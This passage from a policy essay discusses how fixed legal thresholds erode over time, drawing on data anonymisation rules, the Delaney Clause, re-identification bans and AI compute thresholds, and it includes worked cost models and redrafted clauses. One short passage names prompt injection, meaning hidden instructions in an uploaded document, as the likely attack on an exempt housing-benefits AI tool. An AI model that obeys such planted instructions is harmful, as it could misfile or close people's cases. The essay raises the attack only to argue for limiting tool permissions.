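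Suppose a rule costs $2 million to write and saves each company that uses it $5,000 in advice. It pays for itself once 400 companies have used it. At 100 companies a year, that takes four years, so the rule isn't worth writing if technology will make it obsolete in three. Fast progress therefore favours standards, even for fairly common activities.

Companies object that they can't plan around a phrase like "state of the art", and small companies can least afford advice on what it requires. One compromise is to pair such a standard with a list of approved methods that the regulator keeps up to date. Rubinstein and Hartzog (2016), in *Anonymization and Risk*, support a proposal of this kind by Salil Vadhan and colleagues, in which each entry would name a type of data, a way of sharing it and the permitted recipients. A clinic could then check whether its method is approved without hiring a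 statistician. This works only if the regulator keeps revising the list, and the US health department has barely revised the one in HIPAA.

An indexed threshold changes without a vote or an official's decision, which protects it against delay and lobbying, but it locks in somebody's estimate of how fast training efficiency will improve. Suppose a law sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and divides it by three every year. After two years the threshold is 1.1 × 10^25. If efficiency has improved tenfold a year, a developer can by then use 10^24 FLOP to build a model as capable as one that needed 10^26 at the start, so the threshold is 11 times too high. A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021, stops the comparison from drifting but gives nobody a reason to retest an old model.

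*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that lawmakers make it possible to replace a threshold's metric as well as change its value. This matters for thresholds based on training computation because changing the number of operations cannot account for what users gain by letting a finished model work longer.

### The Delaney Clause, a rule that tightened by itself

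A rule can also become stricter than anyone intended. The Delaney Clause, part of a 1958 US law, forbids the Food and Drug Administration to approve a food additive that causes cancer in people or animals. The law counts packaging chemicals as additives if they are likely to get into food, and chemists have become much better at finding traces of them. According to *Regulating Carcinogens in Food* (Merrill, 1978), chemists could detect no less than 50 parts per million in 1958, but twenty years later they could detect parts per trillion. The MSU Center for Research on Ingredient Safety considers it nearly certain that the lawmakers of 1958 weren't thinking of such tiny amounts.

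Materials that experts had thought stayed in the packaging turned out to leave traces in food, so the ban could now apply to them. Merrill compares two substances the FDA dealt with in the 1970s. The agency banned plastic bottles that left less than 10 parts per billion of a suspect chemical in the drink. Saccharin, a sweetener that had caused cancer in rats, was in drinks at about 400 parts per million, at least 40,000 times as much.

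In 1979 an appeals court let the FDA ignore negligible traces when deciding whether a packaging chemical counts as an additive. But in 1987 the same court refused to let it approve two cosmetic dyes under a parallel ban on cancer-causing dyes, although the FDA put the lifetime cancer risk at no more than one in nine million for one and one in 19 billion for the other. The court concluded that Congress wanted an "extraordinarily rigid" ban, and the FDA still follows that reading, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Red Dye No. 3 and the Delaney Clause* (2025). In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of Red No. 3 because the dye causes cancer in male rats, although the agency said the mechanism behind those cancers doesn't occur in people.

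Congress had created one exception in 1962, which lets farmers give animals a cancer-causing feed additive if FDA-approved tests find no residue in the meat, milk or eggs. Congresswoman Leonor Sullivan objected that the government had already spent $10 million removing hormone-treated chickens from sale after it learned that a drug it had considered safe left residues in the skin.

*The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection* (1995), an opinion from the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concluded that the FDA doesn't have to adopt more sensitive tests as they appear. The agency can therefore keep the exception stable by keeping an old test. But once an approved test finds a residue of concern, the FDA can't disregard it on the ground that the risk is small.

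This is the reverse of silent erosion, because the clause's text stayed the same while better measurement made it catch more and more harmless substances. FDLI's *Food Additive Reform* argues for repeal because the clause prevents the FDA from judging the risk at the amounts people actually eat. A defender could reply that an agency under pressure from industry can't weaken such a rule, which is a real advantage.

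Drafters can keep AI rules valid by specifying an amount of risk instead of banning whatever a test can detect. If a law banned models that give "any measurable uplift" to someone building a weapon, a large enough trial could probably show that an ordinary search engine meets that standard too.

### What happens when nobody acts

Most labels continue if nobody does anything, but a label with an expiry date ends. The expiry has to cover copies that recipients already hold, or it will have the same gap as HIPAA's expert certificates, which affect only future releases. The cost model from the first section helps to choose the period. If the next check is *R* years away and the cost of an attack halves every *h* years, the attack must now cost more than

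v × 2^(R/h).

If *v* is $20, the label lasts three years and the cost of an attack halves every year, the attack must cost more than $160 on the day of the test. If the cost halves every six months, the attack must cost more than $1,280.

Renewal is expensive for small organisations. A software company with 200 clients can afford a $15,000 test, but a small clinic might decide not to share its data rather than pay for one. Renewals can also become routine. Congress put expiry dates on several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 and repeatedly extended them.

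If a rule needs revising, the regulator may not revise it. The European Commission still hasn't changed the AI Act's compute threshold. Pressure on the regulator also comes mostly from companies, which know when a threshold covers them and can hire lobbyists, while the people whom an unregulated model may harm don't know they are at risk. Raising a threshold is sometimes right, but the regulator should have to publish its evidence on both the harmless models that the threshold covers and the dangerous ones that it misses.

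Designation adds flexibility without making the rule uncertain for everyone, but the regulator can designate only what it knows about. For nearly 70 years, American food companies have been able to decide for themselves that a new ingredient is safe and sell it without telling the FDA. PBS News' *What additives are in your food?* (2026) reports on a proposal that could require them to notify the agency. Giving notice burdens a company much less than waiting for approval, and it would let the agency check an old exemption when new evidence appears.

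### Judging the release instead of the data

Rubinstein and Hartzog propose the larger change of judging how an organisation releases data instead of whether the data are anonymous. Their model is US data security law, under which compliance can depend on whether a company took reasonable precautions rather than on whether it suffered a breach.

What counts as reasonable would depend on seven factors: how much data there is, how sensitive it is, who receives it, for what purpose, how the holder has altered it, who can access it, and what the people concerned agreed to or expect. The less the holder alters the data, the more tightly it has to control access.

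The mobile operator Orange did roughly this when it released phone data from Senegal for a research contest. It altered the data and gave them only to qualified researchers, who had to keep them confidential and use them for approved projects. The contest attracted more than 60 entries. Netflix, by contrast, had no way to get its ratings back from the contestants who downloaded them.

This approach deals well with silent erosion. The duty to take reasonable care lasts as long as the data are in use, so a hospital can tighten access when attacks get easier, without first deciding whether the records have become personal data again. It also knows from the agreements who has copies. Rubinstein and Hartzog accept that their approach would end many public releases. They want recipients at least to promise not to re-identify anyone, to keep records of how they use the data, and to bind anyone they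 pass the data to.

The main difficulty is deciding what is reasonable. In *Comments on FPF Seattle Open Data Draft Report*, Wood, Altman and colleagues (2018) objected to a plan to let city staff make "flexible, risk-based" decisions about publishing data. They argued that open data managers without statistical training can't make such decisions well. Dallas had published the names of sexual assault victims on its open data portal, and Philadelphia had published sensitive information about gun permit applicants.

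Rubinstein and Hartzog would let industry standards fill in the details, because companies update standards more often than legislatures amend laws. They admit that a practice can be standard and still inadequate. k-anonymity is an example. Their approach therefore suits a university hospital with detailed records and its own statisticians, while a city clerk with a simple table is better off with a dated list of approved formats.

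### Bans on re-identification

A legislature can also ban the harmful act regardless of the label. Rubinstein and Hartzog describe a model law by the privacy consultant Robert Gellman that would make it a felony to re-identify someone deliberately, with prison possible if the aim was profit or harm. Jane Yakowitz would punish only an attacker who tells others a person's identity along with a fact that isn't public, which would leave researchers free to test a dataset's protection.

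Britain made it a crime in 2018 to re-identify people without the consent of the organisation that de-identified the data, with a defence for testers who meet certain conditions. That defence matters because such a ban is easiest to enforce against researchers, who report what they find. In 2016, for example, Australia's health department published claims records for about 2.9 million people, and researchers at the University of Melbourne found they could decrypt the codes that stood for doctors. They told the department, which took the data down. The government then introduced a bill to ban re-identification of its published data, backdated to September, but parliament never passed it.

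The cost model shows whom a ban deters. If *c* is the cost of an attack, *q* the chance of punishment and *F* the penalty, the attack isn't worthwhile when

c + q × F > v.

Suppose an attack costs $5, success is worth $20 and the fine is $10,000. A data broker that sells the results has customers and employees who might report it. If its chance of punishment is 5%, the ban adds $500 to the expected cost of each attack, and the broker stops. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home might face a 0.01% chance, which adds $1. For an attacker in a country that won't cooperate, the ban adds nothing.

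Rubinstein and Hartzog point out that attackers can work in secret on their own computers, and that the harm may not appear for years. If an attacker combined five datasets, it is also hard to say which holder was to blame. A contract is hard to enforce for the same reasons, and it binds only the people who signed it, which excludes anyone who steals the data.

A ban on re-identifying people is still worth having, because the expected penalty doesn't shrink when software improves. It can keep insurers, employers and data brokers from doing so openly, even once it has become easy. But it can't justify calling the data anonymous if the people it binds are likely to ignore it. Similarly, laws against hacking apply however much computation was used to train a model, but they deter only people who expect the police to find them.

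### Measuring how far a rule has eroded

All these methods work better if someone measures how well the assumption behind the rule still holds. For anonymised data, a regulator could keep a file of anonymised records from volunteers whose identities it knows, and pay a team every year to try to identify them with the best tools available. The team would report the cost per correct name at a fixed precision, such as 90%.

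Two results are enough for a rough forecast. If the cost falls from $400 to $100 in two years, it is halving every year. At that rate it will reach $20 in another 2.3 years, so a five-year label would be too long. The regulator should publish the costs but keep the file secret, because developers might otherwise train models on the answers. Even a good team may miss the cheapest attack, so the reported cost is an upper bound on the true cost.

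The regulator could audit a random sample of exempt systems. If 3 of 100 turn out to be dangerous, the share among all exempt systems is probably between about 0.6% and 8.5%. If none are dangerous, the share could still be as high as 3%.

A regulator can then estimate what an outdated threshold costs. Bhatt and Sharma (2026), in *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets*, did this for software that flags Bitcoin transactions as possible money laundering. They calculate the loss from a threshold τ as

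L(τ) = C_miss × misses + C_false × false alarms,

where the two *C*s are the costs of each kind of mistake. The *excess loss* from keeping an old threshold is

L(τ_old) − L(τ_best),

with both losses measured on today's cases.

In this invented example of a compute threshold, missing a dangerous model is 25 times as bad as regulating a harmless one.

| Threshold | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models caught | Loss |
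|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 (old) | 4 | 10 | 110 |
| 10^25 | 1 | 40 | 65 |
| 10^24 | 0 | 200 | 200 |

Keeping the threshold at 10^26 instead of the best value, 10^25, adds 45 to the loss. The other 65 would remain even at 10^25, because computation doesn't separate dangerous models from harmless ones well enough. If that part grows, the regulator needs a different metric, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend providing for such a change.

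Whether to change the threshold depends on the weights given to misses and false alarms. If a miss counts only 10 times as much as a false alarm, thresholds of 10^26 and 10^25 both give a loss of 50, so there is no reason to change. Legislators should choose the weights openly, because deciding how much a missed danger matters is a political judgement.

Bhatt and Sharma found large excess losses in real data, even with recent thresholds that the software had set using the ten preceding periods. When a missed illegal transaction counted 10 times as much as a false alarm, these thresholds produced an average loss of 202 units per period, compared with 134 for the best threshold. When it counted 25 times as much, the losses were 360 and 205.

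More frequent updating didn't help. Thresholds based on only the last few periods reacted to chance variation and increased the losses, while those based on somewhat longer periods were hardly better than leaving the threshold alone. Nobody could have known the best threshold in the comparison in advance, so no regulator can eliminate the excess loss entirely. A regulator that knows of only a handful of dangerous models would have even less data, so it should be wary of changing a threshold every few months.

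### Three clauses, before and after

The redrafts below combine several of these methods. A good clause should still work if an attack becomes ten times cheaper, and it should provide a way to exempt a harmless product that it covers by mistake.

The first clause covers the release of anonymised data. A fixed test might read:

> Data are anonymous if the holder has deleted every field listed in the Schedule.

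A redraft could read:

> This section is based on the assumption that identifying a person in the data costs more than it is worth. A holder may share data labeled as de-identified for two years at a time if an independent test finds that identifying a person costs more than the regulator's current limit. Recipients must agree not to identify anyone and to delete the data when the label expires. Data in a format on the regulator's current list need no test or agreement.

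Suppose the regulator sets the limit at $200, ten times the $20 that a successful attack is worth, and a file passes because attacking it costs $500. A new language model then cuts that cost to $50. Under the old clause, the file still counts as anonymous forever. Under the redraft, the attack remains unprofitable, but the file fails its next test and the recipients must delete it. The same tenfold fall would bring a file that had only just passed to the break-even point. A hundredfold fall would make the attack profitable until the next test, which could be up to two years away. The tenfold margin is too small to protect a senator's record, so the holder should leave it out of the file.

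A hospital's table of flu cases by birth year, sex and large region is harmless, and the regulator's list would let the hospital publish it freely. Defaced brain scans probably wouldn't be on the list, so neuroscientists would have to sign agreements to use them, although Jwa and colleagues think such controls protect few people.

The second clause exempts low-risk systems:

> A system is low-risk if its provider intends it to perform a narrow procedural task.

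The redraft depends on what the system is able to do:

> A system is low-risk while it performs only a narrow procedural task and has no permission to change a person's case or send data outside the office. The provider must register the system's tools and permissions and reassess the system before adding new ones. The exemption ends after three years unless the provider renews it. The authority may publish decisions exempting harmless types of system.

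For the housing benefits tool, the likely attack is an uploaded document with hidden instructions. If writing one that works becomes ten times easier, a tool that can only choose a folder can still do nothing worse than misfile a letter. A tool with a staff account could close somebody's case, but it would already have lost its exemption under the redraft, while the old clause exempts both tools. The redraft still assumes that nobody can easily get around the office's access controls, but the city can test and repair those.

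The company can replace the tool's language model without a new assessment, which saves money when the tool's powers stay the same. But a program that only stamps the date of receipt on each file would lose the exemption, because the stamp changes a person's case. The authority could exempt all date stamps with one decision. If the authority is slow to decide, a small vendor would face high-risk duties for a trivial product, so the law should let the vendor keep selling while its application is pending.

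The third clause sets a compute threshold:

> A model is a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 operations.

The redraft adds a review, a default and a way to correct individual cases:

> A model is a frontier model if its training used more operations than the current limit, which starts at 10^26. Each year the agency must set the limit with the lowest estimated loss and publish its figures. If it misses the deadline, the limit falls by two-thirds. The agency may designate a model below the limit if it has a listed dangerous ability, and must exempt a model above the limit if the developer shows that it has none. Nobody may publish the weights of a frontier model that gains such an ability after $1 million of further training.

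Suppose better algorithms cut the computation needed for a dangerous ability from 10^26 operations to 10^25. The old clause would then miss many models with that ability. Under the redraft, the agency can immediately designate the models it knows about and reconsider the limit within a year. The redraft's last sentence gives a tenfold margin for open-weight models. If the outsiders the agency worries about can spend $100,000, training would have to become more than ten times cheaper before they could add the ability. The margin doesn't help with smaller open models published before the agency has designated them.

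A video generator trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would be a frontier model under either clause. Under the redraft, its developer could avoid the duties by showing that the model has none of the listed abilities. Any company that can afford such a training run could also pay for the tests needed to show this.

The automatic cut is the most contentious part. It gives companies that a lower limit would cover a reason to want the review done on time, whereas under most laws they benefit from delay. But opponents in the legislature could underfund the agency so that it misses reviews, wait until the limit covers ordinary firms, and then use the complaints to repeal the law. Overly strict rules do provoke repeal. In 1996 Congress exempted pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause, four years after a court required regulators to apply it strictly. Allowing no more than two automatic cuts would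 reduce this risk, because they could lower the limit only to 1.1 × 10^25, close to the EU's present threshold.
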